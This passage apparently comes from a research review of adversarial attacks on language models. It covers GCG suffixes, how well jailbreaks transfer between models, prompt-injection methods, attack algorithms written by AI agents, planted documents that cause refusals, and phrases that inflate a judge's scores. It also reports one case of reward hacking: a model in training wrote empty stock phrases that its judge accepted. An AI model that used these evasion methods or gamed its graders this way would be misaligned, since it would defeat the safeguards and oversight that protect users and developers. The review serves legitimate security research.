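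Hoang and colleagues also argue from Bayes' rule that the better a model's judgement, the more likely it is that a reply it judges harmful really is harmful. This is true of any good detector, including one that a developer uses to block replies. The argument does not establish that an attacker can make the model write such replies, which only the experiments can show.

The researchers' own results include counterexamples. The attack succeeded against OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B 98.7% of the time when the model did no reasoning before replying, but 0.2% of the time when it did the most. The researchers credit training that taught the model to recall its safety rules and apply them before answering. In Qwen 3.6 35B, however, turning reasoning on raised the attack's success rate from 44% to 95%. The attack prompt also contained a general instruction of a familiar jailbreak type,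 which alone succeeded more than 80% of the time on two of six leading models. Being good at judging harm is therefore not a weakness in every model, and it explains only part of this attack's success. But models that can identify harmful text quite accurately still produced it, so a failure to recognise harm cannot be the only cause of jailbreaks.

Another difference is that a classifier outputs its label once, whereas a chat model can start to comply with a request and then stop, as Ben-Tov and colleagues showed in experiments with a prewritten opening. A surrogate that uses only the prompt's last token misses any change that occurs during the response.

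### The same attacks on classifiers and a generator

Most comparisons of classifiers with generators use different attacks on each. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of attack on six classification tasks and one generation task to find out whether larger models are harder to attack.

In the classification tasks, a model had to detect spam, decide whether a film review was positive, pick the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords matched, or say which of two words was longer. The researchers built each classifier by replacing a pretrained language model's final layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with one that scores the two labels, and then training the model on 20,000 examples. They used models from Pythia, a family built for research, with 7.6 million to 11.6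 billion weights, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion.

In the generation task, instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models received harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, and GPT-4o judged whether the models answered. Howe and colleagues counted only inputs that a model had handled correctly before the attack, so as not to mistake a lack of ability for a lack of robustness.

All the attacks added a suffix. GCG searched for a ten-token suffix for each input separately, while BEAST added 25 tokens. As a baseline, the researchers tried ten random tokens and redrew them up to 1,280 times.

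The effect of size on the classifiers' robustness varied by task. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, GCG did better against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was comparing word lengths. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat more robust on film reviews and on choosing the more harmless conversation, but not on spam.

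On the generation task, robustness to GCG rose steadily with model size. Howe and colleagues suggest that this is because the instruction-tuned models had received safety training, and larger models learn more from each training example. Their later experiments with classifiers support the claim about learning. But the generation task differed from the other tasks in both training and output, and the study doesn't separate their effects. A classifier with similar training might have improved just as steadily.

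The models also differed before any attack, when the smallest Qwen2.5 model refused only 56% of the harmful requests and the largest refused 98%. Many of the small model's refusals may have been borderline and easy for a weak attack to overturn. Counting only the requests that a model initially refused does not remove this difference.

The success rates also can't be used to determine whether generators are easier to attack than classifiers. The researchers chose the number of search steps for each task to avoid results near 0% or 100%. GCG had ten steps on spam, film reviews and passwords, but two on the other classification tasks. The results show the effect of model size within each task, but a difference in success between two tasks may reflect only the length of the search.

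### More compute for attackers and defenders

More computation gave much more consistent results than larger models did. In almost every setting, attack success rose smoothly as the attack ran for longer. Howe and colleagues fitted the relationship with the formula

s / (1 − s) = k × Cᵃ

where s is the success rate, C is the computation spent on the attack, and k and a are constants for a given model and task. The left-hand side is the odds of success. If a is 0.5, ten times as much computation multiplies the odds by about 3.2. That would raise success from 1% to 3%, or from 50% to 76%. A low success rate in a short test may therefore mean only that the test was short.

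The study's defence was adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels. In each round, the researchers attacked 200 training examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the ordinary data. Five rounds reduced attack success on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness, because they use more computation per example.

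This protection carried over less well to attacks that differed more from those used in training. Classifiers trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack. Training on random suffixes gave less protection against GCG, reducing its success on small models from above 95% to below 75% and helping large models less. Protection also depended on where the attack string appeared. In the spam task, large models kept most of their robustness when the string appeared 90% of the way through the text, while small models kept less. No model had reliable protection when the string came at the beginning. The classifiers had apparently learned, in part, to discount the end of the text. Chat models' protection can be equally narrow, as Claude's refusals of role-play prompts showed in tests by Wei and colleagues.

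Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success after a given amount of adversarial training. They plotted this against the computation used for training, with both on logarithmic scales. If the line has slope m, doubling the training computation multiplies the computation the attacker needs by 2ᵐ. The slope was below 1 for every model size, so attackers gained whenever both sides doubled their computation. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a developer would have to use four times as much computation for training to double the amount the attacker needs.

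The slope describes how quickly the attacker's computation grows, but the starting level also matters, so a slope below 1 does not mean that an attack takes less computation than the defence. The starting level was higher for larger models, which took more computation to attack at any given amount of training. Howe and colleagues say that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. Their evidence comes from classifiers with at most about 12 billion weights, and they did not estimate slopes for the generation task. They also calculated the attacker's computation for a single input, whereas a universal suffix would spread that computation over many inputs.

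### Classifiers that model the whole input

Wallace and colleagues traced many of their universal triggers to shortcuts in the training data, such as a word that usually appears with one label. A model that has to account for the whole input might rely less on such shortcuts. If so, learning the joint distribution could make text generators more robust than ordinary classifiers.

Researchers can test this idea on classification itself. Classifiers that learn only p(y | x), like those described so far, are called discriminative. A generative classifier instead learns how probable the input is under each label, and picks the label y with the largest value of

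p(x | y) × p(y)

By Bayes' rule, this is also the most probable label given the input. Suppose 30% of emails are spam, and an email has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ among spam and 5 × 10⁻⁴¹ among other mail. Multiplying these by 0.3 and 0.7 gives 6 × 10⁻⁴¹ and 3.5 × 10⁻⁴¹, so the classifier labels the email as spam, with a probability of 63%.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built text classifiers of this kind from ordinary next-token models. They put a special token for the correct label at the start of each training text. To classify a new text, they ran the model once with each label and chose the label that made the text most probable.

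The researchers argue that if most training photographs of water birds have water in the background, a discriminative classifier can get most of them right by looking at the background, and then has little left to learn from those examples. A generative classifier must still predict the rest of the picture, including the bird. The researchers checked this on text by measuring the gradient from typical examples, which shows how much each example still changes the model. The gradient soon fell almost to zero in the discriminative classifier but not in the generative one.

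They tested the classifiers on five datasets in which a shortcut fails for some groups or the test data come from a different source than the training data. The generative classifiers did best on all five. Only CivilComments contains text. Its task is to identify toxic online comments, and one shortcut is to rely on mentions of a demographic group. The table shows results for three versions of the same network. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst.

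| What the model learned | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| p(y given x) | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| p(x) and p(y given x) | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| p(x given y) | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The middle row matters most for chat models, which read the request before writing the reply, just as that version reads the text before predicting the label. The joint probability p(x) × p(y | x) equals p(y) × p(x | y), so with perfect models the last two versions would classify every text identically. In practice, only the version that read the label first depended less on the shortcut. Learning to predict the text as well did not help when the label came last, so this experiment gives no reason to expect that modelling whole texts will protect a chat model.

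The generative classifier also lost about 12 percentage points of overall accuracy, and its advantage on the worst group was partly due to a weak baseline. A different discriminative network reached 53.3% on that group, and one trained on balanced classes reached 58.1%, only about three points below the generative classifier.

Li and colleagues used artificial data to examine when the advantage appears. Each example had one reliable feature, a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, and 1,024 features of pure noise. A simple generative method gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 training examples, while a discriminative one relied on the shortcut until it had thousands of examples. When they made the reliable feature much noisier, the generative method did worse on both ordinary and unusual examples. The generative method gives more weight to features that vary little within a class,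 which helps only if the features that matter also vary little.

### Changed data, random noise and deliberate attacks

A classifier that copes with changed data may still fail when some of its input is damaged. Kasa and colleagues compared classifiers on nine text datasets. They deleted random tokens from the input or replaced them with other random tokens, then measured how much of this noise reduced each classifier's F1 score by 10%. The table shows the averages for their largest networks, which had 12 layers. Higher figures mean the classifier tolerated more noise.

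| Classifier | Noise tolerated, deletion | Noise tolerated, replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative encoder | 51% | 32% |
| Next-token model, label first | 38% | 29% |
| Next-token model, label last | 47% | 22% |
| Diffusion model | 54% | 36% |

Being generative did not by itself make a classifier robust to noise. The next-token model with the label first is the kind of generative classifier that did well on CivilComments, but here it tolerated less noise than the encoder, which reads the whole text at once and outputs a label. The same was true of smaller networks with six layers. The diffusion model, which learns to restore masked tokens, did best in the table, probably because its training resembles repairing damaged text. With six layers, it still did best on deletion but did slightly worse than the encoder on replacement.

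Kasa and colleagues did find that generative classifiers had an advantage when training data were scarce. With 12 layers, both the label-first model and the diffusion model were more accurate than the encoder on small datasets. Someone with only a few hundred labelled examples might choose one for that reason, but accuracy on a small dataset doesn't measure resistance to attack.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Kasa and colleagues attacked their classifiers, and random noise can miss weaknesses that an attacker would find. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible suffixes of ten tokens. If one in a million of them made a classifier change its label, about 10⁴¹ would work. A test with 1,000 random suffixes would almost certainly find none of these, whereas a gradient-guided search is designed to find them.

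Li and colleagues cite earlier studies on images in which generative classifiers resisted attacks better than discriminative ones. They also cite evidence that robustness to attack does not carry over to changed data, so neither reliably predicts the other. For text, the experiments by Howe and colleagues are closer to a direct test. Their classifiers were all pretrained to predict large amounts of text before they were trained on labels. GCG could still fool them, which shows that generative pretraining is not enough to make a classifier robust. However, the classifiers were discriminative by the time of the attack, so the result does not rule out an advantage for a classifier that compares p(x | y) for each label.

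### Weaknesses of separate safety classifiers

Services that put a separate classifier in front of a chat model have the weaknesses of both. In *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models*, Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2023) tested two filters available at the time, Facebook's Bot-Adversarial Dialogue classifier and OpenAI's Moderation API, a free service for developers.

When the researchers added ten random words to each test input, the Facebook classifier's average F1 score over seven test sets fell from 72.3 to 39.6. The effect was larger on AdvBench. Since every request in that set is harmful, the classifier's scores there imply that it caught about 58% of the plain requests and 9% of those with random words. Its designers had trained it on conversations in which people used ordinary sentences to try to provoke harmful replies. The Moderation API's average score barely changed,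 but it was only 38.9 to begin with.

Kim and colleagues then tried GCG suffixes that had been optimised against three chat models, Vicuna, Falcon and Guanaco, but not against either filter. Between 85% and 93% of the attacks that worked on a chat model also got past the filter. Random words had confused the Facebook classifier almost as well, so this result need not mean that the chat models and filters shared a specific weakness. The suffix had to be carefully chosen to make the chat model comply, but almost any unfamiliar text could get past the Facebook classifier.

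Training on noisy examples helped a filter resist attacks. The researchers built their own filter, with about a fifth as many weights as Facebook's, and trained one version on inputs followed by 20 random words and punctuation marks. Only 32% to 44% of the successful GCG attacks got past it. It averaged 75.0 on ordinary test inputs, slightly below the 77.1 of a version trained without the noisy examples. GCG suffixes also had 20 tokens and often contained punctuation, so the result shows protection against attacks that resemble the training noise. The researchers also counted an attack as successful if the output contained no refusal phrases, which can overstate the success rate.

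These filters are old, and the layered protections on the services that withstood FAR.AI's fixed prompts in 2026 are probably much stronger. But the 2023 figures may understate how vulnerable the old filters were, because the tests included no adaptive attack.

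## Attacks carried from one task to another

A claim that an attack transfers between tasks can mean that the same string works on a second task, that the same search method finds a working string for the second task, or that both tasks expose the same weakness in a model. An attacker with a string that works on every task needs no access to the second system. An attacker with a general search method still has to run the search again, which usually requires access to the target's weights or many queries. A shared weakness matters mainly to developers, because one repair might stop several attacks.

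### The same string on new data

Early research on transfer seldom tested attacks on a different task. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues listed three levels of transfer: to new data, to a network with a different design, and to both at once. None involves a new task, and even at these levels attacks on text lost much of their effectiveness.

In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) looked for triggers that read more like ordinary English than those of Wallace and colleagues. They took a network that turns random numbers into phrases and adjusted the numbers until the phrase misled a classifier of film reviews. Eight-word phrases cut the classifier's accuracy from 89% to 27% on positive reviews and from 83% to 9% on negative ones. The researchers then tried their phrases on a second classifier, which either had a different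 design or had been trained on a different set of reviews. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the second classifier lost.

| From | To | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM network | BERT network | 14 | 51 |
| BERT network | LSTM network | 41 | 25 |
| Stanford reviews | IMDB reviews | 29 | 18 |
| IMDB reviews | Stanford reviews | 34 | 30 |

The last two rows are a weaker test than a new task would be. Both datasets contain film reviews with the same two labels, so a word that tends to appear in negative reviews in one probably does so in the other. A new task would lack this overlap. A spam filter, for example, has no "negative" label, so it is unclear which mistake the phrase should cause. Classifiers of that period also did only one task each, so changing the task meant changing the model too.

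Chat models can do many tasks, including classification, so researchers began by testing them with existing attacks on classifiers. GLUE is a collection of language tests, such as judging sentiment or deciding whether one sentence implies another. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two adversarial versions of GLUE. AdvGLUE alters the test questions with synonyms, misspellings and paraphrases, and AdvGLUE++ adds examples aimed at newer language models. DecodingTrust, a 2023 evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, used both.

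*TF-Attack* (2024) cites AdvGLUE as a demonstration of transfer, but the transfer is between models rather than tasks. For example, an attacker misspells words in a review to make a classifier mislabel its sentiment, and a chat model is then asked to label the sentiment of the same review. *aiXamine* (2025) ran similar tests on newer models and found that larger models did better on clean prompts but lost much of that advantage on altered ones. Such tests measure whether chat models share classifiers' sensitivity to small edits, but not whether an edit that causes a wrong label also causes a bad summary or a harmful answer.

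### The same string with a new question

In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) changed the task but kept the same model. They attacked Jev, a commercial "typed decision model". A developer writes a question with a fixed set of answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer without generating text. Because the question defines the task, one model can sort news, classify patents and check whether an agent's actions are safe.

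The researchers used nine public datasets and asked a different yes-or-no question about each. For each dataset, they searched for one suffix of at most 32 tokens that turned correct "yes" answers into "no". The search, which needed only Jev's probabilities, randomly changed the words of a suffix, tested up to 5,000 candidates on ten documents each, and kept the best. No suffix could contain a word that named the subject of the question, so the correct answer stayed the same.

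On new documents from their own datasets, the suffixes flipped 43% of answers. The researchers then tried each suffix on the other eight datasets, which gave 72 combinations. On average, a suffix flipped 18% of the answers in these tests. It flipped at least half in 11 combinations and less than a fifth in 51.

A single suffix produced over a third of all the flips in the 72 combinations. The researchers had found it on full scientific papers, with a question about computer science, and it flipped 90% to 100% of answers on five other datasets. Without it, the average share of answers flipped is at most about 13%.

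Oddly, this suffix flipped only half the answers on the dataset it was made for. It also flipped far more answers on news texts than the suffix made for them, which flipped 10%. As with GCG on Llama 2, the searches evidently found strings much weaker than the best possible one. Document length may also have helped, since a suffix that works on a whole paper may easily work on a short news item.

These results are the best evidence that one string can work on several tasks, but the tasks had the same answers. The attacker always wanted "no", and eight of the nine suffixes contained a word for the negative answer. A string that pushes Jev towards "no" can work on questions about sports and chemistry without being related to either subject. Liu and colleagues also found that each answer format has its own trigger, so changing the format may matter more than changing the subject. Jev is also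 a decision model, so its behaviour may not predict well how a string affects a written reply.

Liu and colleagues cite two earlier studies that come closer to text generators, though the attacks in both required access to the model's weights. Lei Xu and colleagues (2022) found triggers on a pretrained language model that misled versions later fine-tuned for other tasks. Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2026) found suffixes that reduced the accuracy of open language models on several classification tasks. Neither study covers free text, since a generator that picks a label is doing the same task as a classifier.

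### Injected instructions with new goals

Prompt injection is a test with more varied output, because the attacker wants an agent to take a particular action. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) presents AutoInject, which uses reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write suffixes that follow a plain statement of the attacker's goal. Most suffixes fail completely, which gives the learner nothing to improve on, so a second model also judges whether each new suffix looks more promising than the best so far.

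To test transfer, the researchers found suffixes on five banking tasks with GPT-5 nano as the target. They then tried the suffixes on other models in two settings. The first combined a fixed malicious goal with 16 banking tasks. The second used eight pairs of user task and malicious goal from banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack.

| Target model | Fixed goal, banking tasks | Eight mixed pairs |
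|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 7.9% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 55.8% |

For all four models, the attack succeeded more often on the mixed pairs, although these should have been harder because most came from areas that the search had not used. Some of the malicious goals in the mixed set were probably easier to achieve. Eight pairs are too few to show how much less effective an attack becomes when the task changes. The attack was also easy to notice, since Gemini 2.5 Flash completed the user's own task in 7% of the mixed runs, compared with 50% without an attack.

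RL-Hammer, another method in the same test, transferred less well. It was trained on 114 banking tasks, and against GPT-5 nano its strings worked on the two banking pairs but on none of the other six. AutoInject's strings succeeded 10% of the time against the same model. The test covered only prompt injection, where the aim is always to make an agent follow an attacker's instruction, so moving from banking to travel is a smaller change than moving from jailbreaks to translation.

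### Running the same search again

A method of searching for adversarial strings can be reused on a new task even if the strings it finds cannot. Wallace and colleagues used one method on classifiers, a question-answering model and GPT-2, changing only the loss. How well this works depends on whether the loss fits the new goal.

GCG's usual loss rewards the model for agreeing to a request, but an attacker who injects instructions needs the agent to call the right tool with the right details, for example to send a payment to a particular account. Chen and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen3 4B. The injected instruction worked 11% of the time by itself, 23% with a GCG suffix and 42.5% with AutoInject. GCG therefore helped on a task it wasn't designed for, but less than AutoInject, which was built for that task.

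In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) studied attacks on model judges. They used a simpler search than GCG, adding one word at a time, to find a phrase that moved almost any summary to first place among 16. When they tried to improve the phrase with GCG, the summaries' average position worsened from 1.03 to 2.42. The phrase was already close to perfect, so GCG had little room to improve it, but the result shows that the more elaborate method is not always better.

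### Attack algorithms designed by AI agents

Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, tested the transfer of methods more directly. They had AI agents write new search algorithms on an artificial task, then used them for prompt injection. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 received the code and results of 33 published methods and a program that scored new methods under a fixed compute limit. The agent proposed a variant, ran it, read the score and tried again.

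The artificial task was to find a 15-token suffix that made a model output ten tokens chosen at random. Random targets have no meaning, so an algorithm cannot do well by exploiting the kind of text a model tends to write. The agent ran 100 experiments on small versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 2 and Gemma, switching to the next model when progress stalled.

The researchers then ran the finished algorithms against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted material. An attack succeeded if a suffix in that material made the model output one fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the best algorithms from Claude Opus 4.6 and another agent, Kimi K2.6, succeeded on all 50 test instructions. The best published method succeeded on 82%, even after a program had tuned its settings.

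This is strong evidence that the method transfers, because the target, the goal and the surrounding text were all new. It is not evidence that a particular suffix transfers, because each attack still searched for its own using Meta-SecAlign's weights. The new goal of outputting one word was also close to the artificial task of outputting ten. Chen and colleagues attacked the same model on hard agent tasks without access to its weights, and succeeded 22% of the time. The comparison with published methods was slightly uneven, because the tuning program worked on one model and Claude on three. This may explain part of Claude's advantage.

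*Claudini* also reports an attack on GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The agents' best algorithm got 80% of 40 harmful requests past the model, compared with 48% for the best published method. But the agents had developed that algorithm on the same model, using a single harmful request, so the result shows transfer between requests, not between tasks.

The agents depended heavily on earlier work. Claude's lowest loss on the random strings was 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 when it started with GCG alone, although it could still search the internet and found another published method there. For GPT-5.5, the loss rose from 1.06 to 6.03. Panfilov and colleagues say that most progress came from combining published ideas and tuning their settings. The comparison measured loss on the artificial task, so it does not show how much the library helped with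 prompt injection.

A method that exploits a quirk of the practice task can score very well there and be of little use elsewhere. In one case, the suffix was longer than the target, so GPT-5.5 produced an algorithm that started by copying the target into the suffix. This algorithm had a loss of 0.04 on new random strings, compared with 2.10 for GPT-5.5's best version without this trick. On Meta-SecAlign, it did worse than both that version and the best published method.

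### Planted text that makes a model refuse

Evidence for a shared weakness would have to show that attacks with different goals exploit the same property of a model. Refusal is a natural behavior to study because an attacker can try to prevent it or cause it, and Noirot Ferrand and colleagues had used GCG for both.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, caused refusals without optimised gibberish. (This is not the Li who studied generative classifiers.) They attacked systems that look up documents related to a question and give both to a language model. Anyone who can add to the document collection, such as an editor of a public wiki, can therefore supply text to the model. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, so it is an attack at the time of use, not poisoning of the training data.

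The attack, TabooRAG, adds one document per question. The document gives a made-up reason why the subject is dangerous, prejudiced or legally restricted, but contains no instruction to refuse. An attacking model writes a draft and tests it on a copy of such a system. If the document ranks too low in the search results, or if the model in the copy still answers, the attacking model tries again. It also keeps a list of approaches that worked for similar questions. The finished document then goes into the real system, which the attacker never queries.

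The researchers used 200 questions from each of three datasets and tested nine target models, counting only questions that a model answered without an attack. TabooRAG's success rate ranged from 46% to 94.5%. When a filter screened the new documents for injected instructions, TabooRAG still succeeded 62% of the time on average, compared with 37% for the best rival attack in each setting. Without the filter, a rival attack that used instructions to make the model refuse did better on one dataset, with success rates up to 99%, but the filter cut its success rate to 7% or less.

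The next table shows how often documents that worked on one model also worked on others, for questions from one dataset.

| Developed on | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 32B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 78% | 58% | 66% | 83% |
| Qwen3 32B | 66% | 73% | 68% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 53% | 62% | 91% |

Documents developed on a small 2024 model worked on GPT-5.2 in 83% of cases. Li and colleagues attribute this to "alignment homogeneity", the idea that different companies train their models to refuse for similar reasons. The explanation is plausible, since the documents contain readable claims about risk and do not depend on one model's reaction to odd tokens. But the judge also counted a reply as a refusal if the model said it was unable to answer. A model that finds a worrying document among ordinary ones may say this because it is unsure which to believe, so the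 success rate may include replies that were not refusals on safety grounds.

The attack is nearly the reverse of a jailbreak, since it makes a harmless question look forbidden. Making a model refuse more readily to prevent jailbreaks may therefore make this attack easier, though the study does not test that directly. All its experiments involve answering questions from documents, so they show that many models share the weakness, but the connection with other tasks is an inference.

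### Text that raises a judge's score

Model judges also grade ordinary answers, and some developers use the grades as rewards in training. Raina and colleagues searched for short phrases that raise the grade of any text when added to the end. They used FlanT5-xl, a model with three billion weights, to find the phrases and then tried them on three other judges. The phrases were mostly elaborate words of praise. The table gives average scores out of 5 for the overall quality of summaries.

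| Judge | No phrase | Four-word phrase |
|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-xl (source) | 3.73 | 4.74 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.74 | 4.44 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.76 | 3.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.92 | 1.83 |

The phrase raised the score on one of the three new judges and slightly lowered it on the other two. Phrases aimed at scores for a conversation's continuity transferred much better, to nearly all the judges. The researchers searched for a separate phrase for each dataset and each quality, so their success on both summaries and conversations again shows that the method transfers between tasks.

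Having the judge choose the better of two texts gave considerable protection. With FlanT5-xl as the judge, adding a phrase to one text raised that text's chance of being chosen from 50% to between 51% and 57%. In this setup, the phrase has to work whatever the other text contains and whichever text comes first.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found an even simpler failure by accident. They were training a model with rewards from a judge that compared each answer with a correct one. The model stopped solving problems and wrote only stock phrases that usually introduce a solution, and the judge accepted them. The researchers then tested ten such empty answers, including single punctuation marks, on five sets of problems ranging from school arithmetic to general knowledge.

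On a set of questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted the empty answers 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5 72B 51%, GPT-4o 10%, and GPT-o1 and Claude 4 less than 1%. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes rates of 80% to 90% across a range of models that includes GPT-o1 and Claude 4, but on this set neither of them accepted any of the ten answers more than 4.1% of the time.

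The same few strings worked on several kinds of problem, but the judge's task was always to decide whether an answer matched the reference. This is therefore another case of transfer between datasets rather than tasks. The weakness was easy to fix. Zhao and colleagues trained new judges on 20,000 additional examples in which the answer stopped after its opening sentence and the correct verdict was "no". These judges accepted almost none of the empty answers on any of the five sets, and agreed with people about as well as the original judges did.

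### One weakness or several

In all these attacks, an outsider's text changes a decision that should depend on something else. A planted document affects whether a question seems safe, and a word of praise affects how good a summary seems. Described this broadly, the weakness follows from how language models work, since every input token can influence the output. A more useful claim would predict that models vulnerable to one attack are also vulnerable to another, or that a fix for one also protects against the other.

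Some evidence counts against such a prediction. Liu and colleagues gave Jev common injected instructions in 10,240 tests, and none changed a correct answer, yet their suffixes changed 43% of answers. Meta-SecAlign resisted nearly all handwritten injections but failed against optimised ones. If resistance to one attack predicts so little about resistance to another on the same task, it is unlikely to predict much about resistance on a different task. Trying Raina's phrases on the judges that Zhao and colleagues repaired would test this directly.

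The evidence for transfer between tasks is strongest for search methods. Researchers have reused these methods across classification, forced output, prompt injection and grading, usually after adapting the loss to the new goal. They have hardly tested whether a single string can attack text generators on different kinds of task. The obvious experiment would be to take a suffix that makes a chat model answer harmful requests, add it to documents that the same model has to summarise or translate, and check whether it does more damage than random suffixes of the same length.

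## Measuring transfer between models

An attacker who cannot see a commercial model's weights can develop a prompt on an open model, then try it on the commercial one. Studies of this strategy report success rates from zero to 100%. The rates vary partly because models and attacks differ, and partly because studies allow different numbers of prompts and replies before counting a failure.

### Suffixes from Vicuna on commercial models

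In 2023, Zou and colleagues ran GCG, the gradient-guided suffix search, on two sizes of the open model Vicuna at once, using 25 harmful requests. They made two suffixes this way and a third by adding two sizes of another open model, Guanaco, to the search. They then attached the suffixes to 388 test requests and sent these requests to five commercial models.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
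|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request for an agreeable opening | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one suffix works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

On every model except Claude 2, at least one suffix did much better than asking for an agreeable opening. The figures for PaLM 2 are not comparable with the others because the researchers took eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. They set the GPT and Claude models to give the same reply every time.

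Suffixes from shorter GCG runs sometimes transferred better than those from longer runs, because the later steps fitted the suffix too closely to the source models. Joining three suffixes into one raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47% to 80% but lowered it on GPT-4 from 29% to 24%. GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the longer prompt and responded with a request for clarification.

Zou and colleagues guessed that the suffixes worked well on OpenAI's models partly because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. The high figures for GPT-3.5 fit this guess. The results for PaLM 2 fit it less well, although the extra replies make them hard to interpret. The success rate on Claude 1 rose from 3% to 38% when the search used Guanaco as well as Vicuna, which also suggests that the choice of source models matters for reasons other than training on ChatGPT's outputs.

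### Repeating the test on 13 open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, ran GCG on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They made three suffixes for each combination and reported the average percentage-point increase in success over the plain request. They used the same 25 requests for the search and the test, so only the model changed, which should have made transfer easier than in the 2023 experiment.

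Some suffixes transferred to MPT 7B and Guanaco 7B. The average increase was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Developers had trained these three models with comparisons between better and worse responses, a usual step in safety training. The suffixes also failed on OpenChat 3.5, which had not had this safety training, so the training method does not explain every failure.

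Running the search on well-protected models did not help either. Meade and colleagues tried nine combinations of Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling models, and none produced suffixes that transferred consistently. Suffixes made for the 7B version of Llama 2 did not reliably work on the 13B version, or vice versa. However, the suffixes made for the 13B version raised success on that model by only 4 points on average, so their failure on the 7B version is weak evidence about transfer.

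The two studies conflict less than the second one's title suggests. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They averaged over suffixes, whereas Zou and colleagues reported the better of two or counted a success if any suffix worked. If three suffixes work on 60%, 3% and 0% of requests, the average is 21% but the best is 60%. An attacker can try several suffixes and keep the best, so the higher figure is closer to the practical risk. The average better predicts the result of a single GCG run.

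The later study also judged responses with Llama Guard instead of a list of refusal phrases, which would remove some false successes. Meade and colleagues claim that most GCG runs fail to find a suffix that works on most other models, but they do not deny that transferable suffixes exist.

They also found that models trained only to imitate good responses were much easier to attack. The search took fewer steps on these models, and suffixes from other models transferred to them more easily. These models include Vicuna and one that the researchers trained on replies from Llama 2. The latter gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain harmful requests, but Meade and colleagues argue that this kind of training teaches a model to refuse without making it robust to attack. Successful transfer to these models may therefore reflect their weak protection more than any similarity to the source model.

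### Similar models and strong attacks

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell and colleagues (2026) looked for properties that predict transfer across many models and attacks. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights. They applied 33 jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests and collected ten replies to each prompt from each model, about two million in total.

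A judge scored every reply from 0 to 1. For a given jailbreak prompt, let s₁ to s₁₀ be the scores of a model's ten replies. The researchers used two summaries of these scores:

strength on the source model = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success on the target model = the largest of s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀

If a model refuses nine times and answers fully once, the prompt has a strength of 0.1 but a success of 1. The difference often matters, because nearly a fifth of the prompts had both 0 and 1 among their ten scores. Transfer in this study therefore means that the target gives a harmful answer at least once in ten tries.

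The researchers also needed to measure how similar two models are inside. Their internal activity cannot be compared number by number, because the networks differ in size and arrange information differently. Instead, Angell and colleagues gave both models the same harmless prompts and checked which prompts each model treats as close to one another. If k is the number of nearest neighbours considered for each prompt, the similarity for one prompt is

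(number of neighbours that both models have in common) / k

and the similarity of the two models is the average over all prompts. If each model has ten nearest neighbours for a prompt about baking bread, and four of them are the same, the similarity for that prompt is 0.4. Few pairs of models scored above 0.5 overall.

Jailbreaks transferred more often between similar models. Jailbreaks that were stronger on the source model also transferred more often. Harmless prompts are enough to find the link between similarity and transfer, even though they do not directly involve refusal. But similar models may also have similar training data, abilities or safety training, any of which could affect transfer. A correlation across 20 models from three families cannot separate these possible causes.

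### Copying a model with harmless answers

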